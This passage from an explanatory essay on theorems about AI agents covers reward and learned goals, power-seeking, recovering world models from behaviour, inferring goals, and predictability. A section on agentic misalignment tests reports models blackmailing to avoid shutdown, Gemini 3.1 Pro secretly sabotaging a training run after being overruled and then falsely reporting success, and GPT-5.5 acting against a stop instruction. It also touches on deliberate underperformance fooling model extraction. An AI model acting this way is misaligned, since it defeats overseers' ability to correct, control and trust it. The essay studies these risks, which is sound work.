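Even if we know the reward that developers used, we may not know what the trained system is trying to do. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries various actions, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make it more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. The network doesn't have to represent the reward at all. Hutter defined AIXI to seek reward, but a trained network's behavior depends on its adjusted connections, which may not make it seek reward.

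Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". As Turner and Tadepalli summarise it, reward changes how the network generalises, but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, and considers the later work on retargetable agents more realistic.

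Two experiments that Thorstad recounts show how a learned goal can differ from the reward. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful, then chopped down whole forests in new environments. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. A badly chosen reward is a different problem, as when an agent that lost points for every dry tomato it could see earned a high score by putting a bucket over its head.

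These experiments make it harder to apply a theorem about reward functions to trained systems. They also mean that well-intentioned developers can't guarantee a safe goal just by choosing a sensible reward, since an agent trained on one can still end up hoarding keys.

The theorems may still be relevant, for two reasons. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, changing the reward could still redirect the agent, and their results might apply to it. Some training algorithms also provably approach the optimal policy if they run for long enough. Anyone who thinks such a method is safe only because it stops short of the optimum should be able to explain why it will stop in time.

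Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to lessen as systems train on more varied situations, and points out that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. He also told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it wouldn't and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a badly worded instruction needn't lead to disaster, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do when it has tools and a long task to finish.

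### How much does power predict?

Tarsney studies the question without assuming that agents maximise rewards over time. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. All we know about the agent's preferences is that it doesn't value every outcome equally, so we treat its utility function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

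Suppose one branch gives the agent every lottery over outcomes that another branch does, and some others. The agent is then more likely to choose the first branch. If the first branch extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Few real choices are this simple, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others. We can try to compare such options by relabelling outcomes, as Turner's theorem does with states, but Tarsney shows that the prediction can then disappear. In his example, an agent can go up and accept a single lottery, or go down and choose between two:

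| Option | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The first lottery available by going down is the one available by going up with A and B exchanged, so going down offers a relabelled copy of what going up offers, plus another lottery. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up, and one that prefers B to A will go down. A random agent is equally likely to do either, because the extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

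Tarsney also proves that no notion of power that predicts random agents' choices can rank every pair of options. Comparisons become easier as power approaches the absolute, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every possible lottery available, and no other position could offer it more. He concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. We have never observed such agents, though they are the ones we would most need to predict.

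### Models that act on their own motives

Researchers can also look for unwanted motives in the language models that now work as agents. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and the company has since reported substantial progress in preventing this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a later report on Anthropic's research blog, describes tests of models from six developers in new simulated workplaces. It distinguishes a model that helps a user do harm from one that acts on its own motives against the user's instructions.

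In one scenario, a model works as a research agent for an AI company. The team plans to train another model in a way that removes its internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would stop that model from saying it withdraws consent, and the project lead has overruled the objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the training program needed with one full of zeros, so the training went ahead without removing anything. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead questioned it directly.

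Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly, in a single run. Open interventions were much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

Lynch and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one using particular models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so these mentions of a test don't clearly explain the sabotage.

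We can't tell from these tests whether the power-seeking theorem applies to language models. The theorem is about many different goals that favour the same means, whereas this scenario gives every model the same specific reason to object. Gemini also gained no money or computing power from the file of zeros, which was a way to stop one experiment.

The results do count against the assumption that a model with good moral understanding will leave people in control. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 works for the founder of a failed start-up and finds that he has paid himself $35,000 while understating how much money is left for investors. In one run, it reported him to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. Many people would sympathise with what it did, but its sense of right and wrong made it harder for the user to control.

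Researchers could test instrumental convergence more directly by giving one model many unrelated goals and, for each goal, letting it choose between an action that leaves no further choices and one that leaves several. They could then count how often it kept its options open and measure how much it would give up to do so.

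## Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

An agent can keep its options open only if its policy somehow reflects which actions lead to which outcomes. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether this requires a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Richens and colleagues note that later work largely supports him, because developers have trained agents to do a wide range of tasks without building a world model into them. But such agents may acquire a model during training even if nobody planned it, and several selection theorems show that under certain conditions they must.

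### The good regulator theorem

"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, proves a weaker result than its title, which people still quote as if it were the theorem. As Richens and colleagues explain, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count such a policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state.

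A fan that never stops might keep a greenhouse as steady as any controller could. "Always on" is a deterministic policy, so it would count as a model of the greenhouse, although nobody could use it to predict what would happen if the fan stopped. Nayebi avoids this problem by testing agents on a mixture of tasks in which no single action is nearly always right.

### Adapting to a changed environment

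A thermostat can keep a room warm without any information about how heating works. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder. An agent that kept the room warm however people rewired the house would need to track what each part does.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. They describe an environment by a causal model, which records what causes what and how likely each effect is given its causes. An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, smoke is good evidence of fire, but switching on a smoke machine doesn't start a fire. An agent that has only watched might know how often smoke and fire occur together but not which causes the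 other, so it couldn't tell whether the smoke machine would start a fire.

Levine illustrates the proof's method with a choice between two medical treatments. Here is a version with numbers. An illness has two strains. Treatment B cures 40% of patients with either strain. Treatment A cures only patients with the first strain, at a rate the tester doesn't know. The tester sets the share of patients who have the first strain, tells the agent what it is, and asks which treatment it would give to a patient whose strain it can't see.

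When the share is small, B is better. As the tester raises the share, the agent switches to A at some point, say at 50%. If the agent has no regret, the two treatments must be equally good at that share. Half of A's success rate therefore equals 40%, so the tester has learned, without asking the agent, that A cures 80% of patients with the first strain.

The tester's estimate is less exact when the agent is slightly worse than the best. If the agent's regret can be as high as 4 cures per 100 patients, it might switch anywhere between 45% and 55%, and the estimate would fall between 73% and 89%. Halving the maximum regret to 2 cures per 100 narrows that range to between 76% and 84%.

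Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure for every variable that affects the agent's utility, directly or indirectly. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to keep its utility high despite disturbances, an agent must account for whatever directly affects the utility, whatever affects those causes, and so on. The recovered model is exact if the agent has no regret, and for small regrets its error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for each intervention.

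The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The tester must know the agent's utility function. The agent must know which intervention is in force and do well under every intervention, including those that hide some of its observations. The theorem also has exceptions, though only in finely balanced environments. For instance, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affect which action is best.

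Richens and Everitt's result also covers only choices that affect the agent's score directly, without first changing some other part of the environment. That excludes most of what robots and software agents do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and handles tools.

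### New goals in the same environment

In the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, the agent's goals vary while the environment stays fixed. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and has at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can get from any state to any other, though it may take many tries.

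A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action in one of them, now, at the next step or eventually. The tester can combine simple goals into sequences and join several sequences with "or". The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each repair step is to work and how easy it is to find an engineer.

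The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The theorem states that anyone who knows the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If *P* is 0.5 and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent (δ = 0) and 0.10 for one that may do only half as well as possible (δ = 0.5). If *n* is 1,001, the error is also at most about 0.07 for an agent that may do only a tenth as well as possible (δ = 0.9). So even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model, provided it achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on long enough goals.

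The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.01 and *n* is 101, the error for a perfect agent can be as large as 0.014, which is more than *P* itself. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to distinguish an accident that happens one time in a hundred from one that never happens. This gap matters for safety because rare outcomes may be the ones people most want to know about.

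### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on one of two results. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes opens, and the tester wants to know how often. The robot must push the door 50 times, coming back to it after each push. It can achieve the goal in either of two ways:

- start by raising its left arm, and have the door open at most *k* times;
- start by raising its right arm, and have the door open more than *k* times.

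This goal has a depth of 101, with one step for the arm and two for each push. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should start with the arm that goes with the more likely result.

If the door opens with probability 0.3, it will open about 15 times in 50. The chance of more than 14 openings is 55%, and the chance of at most 15 is 57%. A perfect robot therefore changes arms when *k* reaches 15, and the tester divides 15 by 50 to get 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose a result that is only half as likely as the other, but it still has to change arms when *k* is 14, 15 or 16. The seller in the urn game used the same method when he varied the ticket price until the agent stopped buying.

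Agents with only one-step goals don't need a model of the world. Suppose an agent has to make a light turn green at the next step, and it presses the first of two buttons. We can infer that the first button is at least as likely to work as the second, but both might work 1% of the time or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of even a perfect one-step agent puts no limits on any single transition probability.

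### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 with goals of depth up to 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth up to 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the corresponding errors were 0.066 and 0.031.

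The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because they did well on average. However, the agents already had world models, since each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with them. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without a model acquire one. The agents' mistakes probably also explain why, after 10,000 steps of training, increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031.

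### Random choices

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random, although many trained agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption but needs the failure rate to be below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds half the time for every *k*. That is always at least half the best possible success rate, yet the agent's choices carry no information about the door. The method still works below 1/2, but less precisely. For *P* = 0.5, 50 pushes and a failure rate of 0.4, the error bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.09 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

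Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The tester can ask a perfect agent to choose between having the door open on the next push and having it stay shut for several pushes in a row. If the agent prefers the door opening to it staying shut for four pushes, but prefers it staying shut for three pushes to it opening, the chance that a push opens the door must be between 28% and 32%.

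Nayebi allows random choices too, and requires only that the agent's regret be low on average. The argument starts from a short lemma about choosing between two options. If *w* is the probability that the agent picks the worse one, then

regret = *w* × (difference between the two success rates) / (the higher success rate).

Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the agent's regret is 0.15. Then 0.15 = *w* × 0.6/0.8, so *w* is 0.2, and the agent makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. As a check, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 15% below the best possible 0.8.

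If the two options succeed 52% and 48% of the time, an agent that always picks the worse one has a regret of only 0.08. Low regret is therefore informative only about choices where one option is clearly better. This weaker assumption also weakens the result. In the 2025 theorem, deep enough goals make up for any failure rate below 1, whereas in Nayebi's version the limit on the error stays above the agent's average regret, however deep the goals are.

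### Agents that can't see everything

Cifuentes's result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. In the second case, the agent can never learn where it is, but Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and that the agent has unlimited time. It can wander at random until it has pushed the door 50 times, without noticing that it has. It needs knowledge only for its first move. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

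Nayebi asks what an agent has to remember. Suppose two office buildings have identical lobbies. Going left leads to the exit 80% of the time in the first building and 20% in the second, and going right has the opposite chances. The agent saw the address on its way in. If its memory is in the same state in both lobbies, it goes left with the same probability in both, so it makes the wrong choice half the time on average. By the lemma, its average regret is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Any agent with a lower average regret must have remembered something about the address.

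The trace need not be a probability, because the agent would choose the same direction whether the chance were 60% or 80%. To recover the probability, the tester can let the agent choose between betting on the exit and entering a lottery, and vary the lottery's odds as the seller varied his prices. Nayebi proves that this works on average, but not very precisely. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error can be as large as 0.15.

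Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and every good policy is likely to pass through that state, the agent's memory there must differ between the two environments. But a single bit that means "turn left here" would meet that requirement. To recover how each environment works from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the memory is also sufficient to predict how well each action would serve a set of extra goals about the next state, an assumption that already contains most of the conclusion.

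### Do the theorems apply to real AI systems?

In all these results the tester chooses the tasks, and some of the tasks are close to questions about probabilities. Cifuentes remarks that for goals like the one with the door, the agent has to understand only the arithmetic of which result is more likely. So it is not very surprising that an agent that does well on them contains the answers. Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that many other sets of tasks would probably work as well, and their experiment did use a simpler set than their proof. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it for the tasks people give to AI systems, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight.

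The assumption that an agent can always return to an earlier state is also unrealistic. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it and try again. Outside a simulation, an agent rarely encounters exactly the same state twice.

Even in a small, reversible environment, an agent may lack knowledge that its tasks don't require. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a boiler always change together. An agent can achieve any goal if it knows how each action changes the pair, even if it doesn't know which one causes the other to change. It would need that knowledge only if someone altered the boiler. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

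An exact model of what actions do may also leave open what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with an example much like this one. A hidden coin flip controls a light with two buttons, A and B. In the first design, either button turns on the light if the coin lands heads. In the second, A works on heads and B works on tails. Each button works half the time in both designs, so an agent can do equally well without knowing which design it has. But if the agent presses A and the light comes on, B would also have worked in the first design and would have failed in the second.

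An agent might also "contain" a model only as the printed table did in the urn game, as information an observer can recover from its choices. No real network has room for a table listing a first move for every goal, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. This is a good reason to suspect that a network that did well on all of them would calculate its moves from something more compact. But this argument is separate from the theorems, and it doesn't imply that people could read whatever the network uses.

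### Uses in interpretability and safety

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, usually look for world models with a probe, a small program trained to read information such as the positions of pieces on a game board from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, it may be unclear how much of the knowledge was in the network and how much the probe learned itself. The method of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem and needs no access to the network's internals. It also gives researchers a reason to keep studying those internals, because a network's internal activity determines its policy, so any model recoverable from the policy must also be recoverable from the activity.

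Probes have an advantage when an agent knows a lot but plans badly, because its poor choices would make it look ignorant while a probe might still find the knowledge. Richens and colleagues suggest a partial solution for agents with false beliefs. If we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same calculation recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. An observer could then compare the recovered model with the real environment. This approach requires far less consistency than Savage's theorem, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

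Several safety proposals need a good model of the environment, for example to check an AI's plan before it acts. People may not be able to build one for a domain that the AI understands better than they do. Richens and colleagues propose extracting the model from the AI, and their theorem guarantees that the extracted model becomes more accurate as the AI gets better at long tasks.

At present this would be practical only in very small environments. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. At 50 questions each, that makes 100,000, or about 12,000 if the tester searches efficiently for each switching point. A company's computer network has too many states to list. Levine poses a related open problem for the causal version of the theorem, which is how many trials an observer needs when each trial shows only one action rather than the agent's exact probabilities.

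Extraction also relies on the agent doing its best. If an AI deliberately did badly on some of the tester's goals, it would violate the assumption about its failure rate, and the tester could end up checking the AI's plans against a false model.

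## If an agent is rational, can an observer predict what it will do?

To recover a world model from an agent's choices, the tester has to know the agent's goal. For example, if we know a dog wants food, we can infer where it believes the food is from where it goes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both an AI system's beliefs and its goals, and that many different combinations of the two would explain the same behaviour.

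### Two robots on the same road

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge in 10 minutes or go round by road in 20. A delivery is worth 10 to it, and every 10 minutes of travel subtracts 1 from that value. The robot estimates a 20% chance that the bridge will collapse as it crosses. Crossing therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and the road has a value of 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot takes the road.

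Another robot has no doubts about the bridge but gets an extra 2 from passing a charging station on the road. For this robot, crossing is worth 9 and the road is worth 10, so it also takes the road. Both robots maximise expected utility, and an observer could watch a thousand deliveries without telling them apart.

Then an engineer certifies the bridge as safe, and both robots believe the engineer. The cautious robot switches to the bridge, which is now worth 9 to it, while the other stays on the road. If the city had removed the charging station instead, the cautious robot would have stayed on the road and the other would have switched to the bridge.

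### Inferring goals from behaviour

In classical inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows how the environment works infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming that the agent acts optimally. Even then, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell explained in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives a trivial example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

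Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, which changes no choices. An observer can reduce the rest by watching the agent in other environments, just as removing the charging station would distinguish the two robots. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let an experimenter choose a series of environments. Agents that choose partly at random, but favour better actions, reveal more, because how often they choose an action shows how much better it is than the alternatives. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that for one standard model of such agents, two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant.

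These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were concerned with people, who often make systematic mistakes, but their argument applies to any policy. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, and watching the agent in more environments may not help.

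An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them. They show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. (This is much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.)
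- The reward is −1 for whatever action the policy takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits the policy also determines it, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. A short program can build each of these three explanations from the policy, so they are hardly more complex than it.

We can also reverse a sensible explanation of behavior by assuming the opposite goal and a tendency to fail at it. A chess player who wants to win and usually plays well can instead be described as one who wants to lose and is terrible at losing. Both descriptions fit the same moves, and the reversed one is only slightly longer. A machine that adopted the reversed description would try to help the player lose.

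Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. Such an explanation would have to specify a person's biases precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, as Solomonoff's prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

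Rationality is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the chess player who is terrible at losing, because a rational player who wanted to lose would lose. It doesn't help with the two robots, because both are rational.

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how well an observer can infer an agent's motives and moral outlook from its behaviour in a simple case. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Classifiers trained on records of play identified the motive 98–100% of the time but the moral outlook only 34% of the time, where guessing would score 11%. A character that wants wealth keeps seeking valuables, but one that helps a stranger may be kind or may expect a favour in return.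 The classifiers had advantages that an observer of a real AI would lack, including a complete list of possible motives and thousands of labelled examples. They did worse on characters played by other models.

### How far does past behaviour limit future choices?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume much more about the agent and ask what an observer can then prove. Their AI has a causal model of its environment and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer knows the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has seen the results of every decision in the training environment. The AI is "grounded", meaning that its model predicts those results correctly. The environment then changes. The AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in the changed environment, and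 strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes |
| 2 | low | no | yes |
| 3 | low | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes |
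| 5 | low | no | no |

B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure high.

The AI has data on how types 1 and 4 respond to the treatments with high blood pressure, because they already had it. It has no such data on the other three types, who make up 60% of patients. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that both fit everything in the table. In the first, B would now cure types 1, 3, 4 and 5, and A would cure only type 4. An AI with this model expects B to cure 80% of patients and A 20%, so it chooses B. In the second, A would cure every type except type 1, and B would cure only types 1 and 4. An AI with this model expects A to cure 80% and B 40%, so it chooses A.

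The observer can still work out a range for the AI's estimate of B's advantage. Among the 40% of patients who already had high blood pressure, B cures everyone and A cures half, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the advantage. For the other 60%, the AI might believe anything from A curing everyone and B curing no one to the reverse. Its estimate is therefore between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

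Let *s* be the share of patients who already had high blood pressure. In a case like this one, where treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out A if and only if

*s* × (B's success rate among those patients − A's success rate among them) > 1 − *s*.

With success rates of 100% and 50%, *s* must be more than 2/3. If *s* were 90%, the left side would be 0.45 and the right side 0.10, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. So the AI is easiest to predict when the new situation was common in training, which is also when people have least reason to worry.

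Other assumptions give other ranges for B's advantage in the AI's estimation:

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| The second drug makes everyone's blood pressure high | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| As above, but the AI's beliefs about the training results may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| As above with exact beliefs, but the AI has its own idea of recovery, which agrees with at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
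| No second drug, but 90% of new patients have high blood pressure for unknown reasons (range for those patients) | −0.55 to 1 |
| The AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 to 1 |

The last range covers the whole scale, and Bellot and colleagues prove that it does so regardless of what the AI did in training. The range also covers the whole scale if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the utility that people measured.

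Real systems also don't maximise perfectly. Bellot and colleagues model this by supposing that an AI reliably rejects a decision only if another is better by more than some margin λ. To make a prediction, the observer then needs the left side of the inequality to exceed the right by more than λ. In the case where 90% of patients already had high blood pressure, the difference is 0.35, so the observer could still predict an AI with a λ of 0.3, but not one with a λ of 0.4.

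Extra information can narrow the range. For example, when a change will affect both blood pressure and diet, it helps if the AI has also learned the effects of its treatments where only the diet changed. Knowing the causal structure helps too. If the AI believed that nothing hidden influences both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect patients on the second drug to do as well as those who already had high blood pressure, so it would choose B. A weaker version of this assumption, in which a measured factor accounts for part of the connection, also narrows the range.

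An observer cannot infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour. For example, one definition of fairness depends on whether a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that even an observer with complete knowledge of the AI's behaviour in training can narrow its belief about this only to a range as wide as the utility scale.

These are worst-case results, and they cover every model that fits the data, however contrived. Developers may be able to make better predictions by studying how similar systems generalised. They can also look for an agent's beliefs inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this to judge an agent's actions by what it believes as well as by what is true. But assuming that the agent is rational would not be enough for the hospital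 to predict the treatment.

### Rational players who watch each other

An observer whose predictions affect the agent has a further problem. Foster and Young studied it in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), using matching pennies. Ann and Bob each turn a coin to heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If the loser always pays a dollar, each player should choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each can predict the other's probabilities exactly.

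Now suppose the coins determine whether the prize is an ice cream, a milkshake, a Coke or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. If Ann is confident that Bob will play tails, she will play tails. If Bob is good at predicting Ann, he will foresee this and play heads, so Ann's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

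But a rational player chooses at random only if both options are equally good. At any point in the game, Bob's prediction can take only a finite number of values, because it depends on his initial beliefs and a finite record of play. The value he places on each prize could be any number in some range, so the probability that any of those predictions would leave him exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true of Ann. So in every round, at least one of them predicts badly.

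This argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn from each other's moves, if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that a positive fraction of that player's predictions remain substantially wrong.

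Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that Bayesian players do learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability to the other's actual strategy. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose Ann and Bob each assume that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed, unknown bias. Given these beliefs, each will almost always have a definite best move, so neither actually does what the other assumes. (Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agents meet the condition only with the help of their imaginary oracle.)

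The theorem is about the players, and someone who only watches may still notice regularities, such as how often Ann plays heads in the long run. An inspector who checks half of an AI's work is more like a player if the AI is trying to guess which half. The inspector can at least choose the half at random, without predicting what the AI will do.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. An amateur can't predict its moves but can still be nearly certain of losing to it.

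*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an amateur assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The amateur therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much easier game against RandomBlue, because only Deep Blue chooses its moves to help it win. For the same reason, a strange move by Deep Blue is probably better than it looks, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

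This kind of forecast requires knowing the player's goal as well as its skill. If Deep Blue were trying to lose, its skill would be a reason to predict that it would lose. Evidence tends to bring agents' beliefs together but not their goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. So as an AI becomes more capable, its beliefs should become easier to guess, but not its goals.

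Predicting the outcome is enough for safety if people know the AI's goal, are confident that the AI can achieve it, and would accept any means it might use. Chess meets these conditions because the rules define winning and no legal move can hurt anyone. A program that searches for mathematical proofs may meet them too, if all it can do is submit proofs to a reliable checker. A customer of the delivery robots can be fairly confident that the parcel will arrive, since both robots have the goal of delivering it. But an engineer who wants to know how many robots will cross the bridge needs to know about the charging station.

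Most tasks that people give AI agents are more like the engineer's problem, because people also care how the agent completes them. Much of the evidence about an agent's goal comes from its past behaviour, which may fit several goals. A wrong guess about the goal causes more prediction errors when the agent is more capable. An observer who wrongly believes that a weak chess player is trying to win may still predict the result correctly by luck, but the same mistake about a player as strong as Deep Blue would make the prediction wrong almost every time.

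## Do language models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule?

An observer who knows an AI's goal still has to guess its beliefs. This would be easier if the AI updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Researchers have tested whether language models do this, using "belief" to mean a probability that a model states, assigns to a possible next word, or encodes in its internal activity. The results depend heavily on how they ask and on whether the model can reason before it answers.

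### Why predicting text might produce a Bayesian

While a model learns to predict text, its penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the next word is "red" 60% of the time. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.98 for 0.9. The average penalty is lowest when the probability is right, so the penalty is one of the strictly proper measures that Greaves and Wallace's theorem requires.

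Now suppose that the training text consists of records of the urn game, and that the player puts each ball back before drawing the next. Among records that begin with a red ball, the second ball is red

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3

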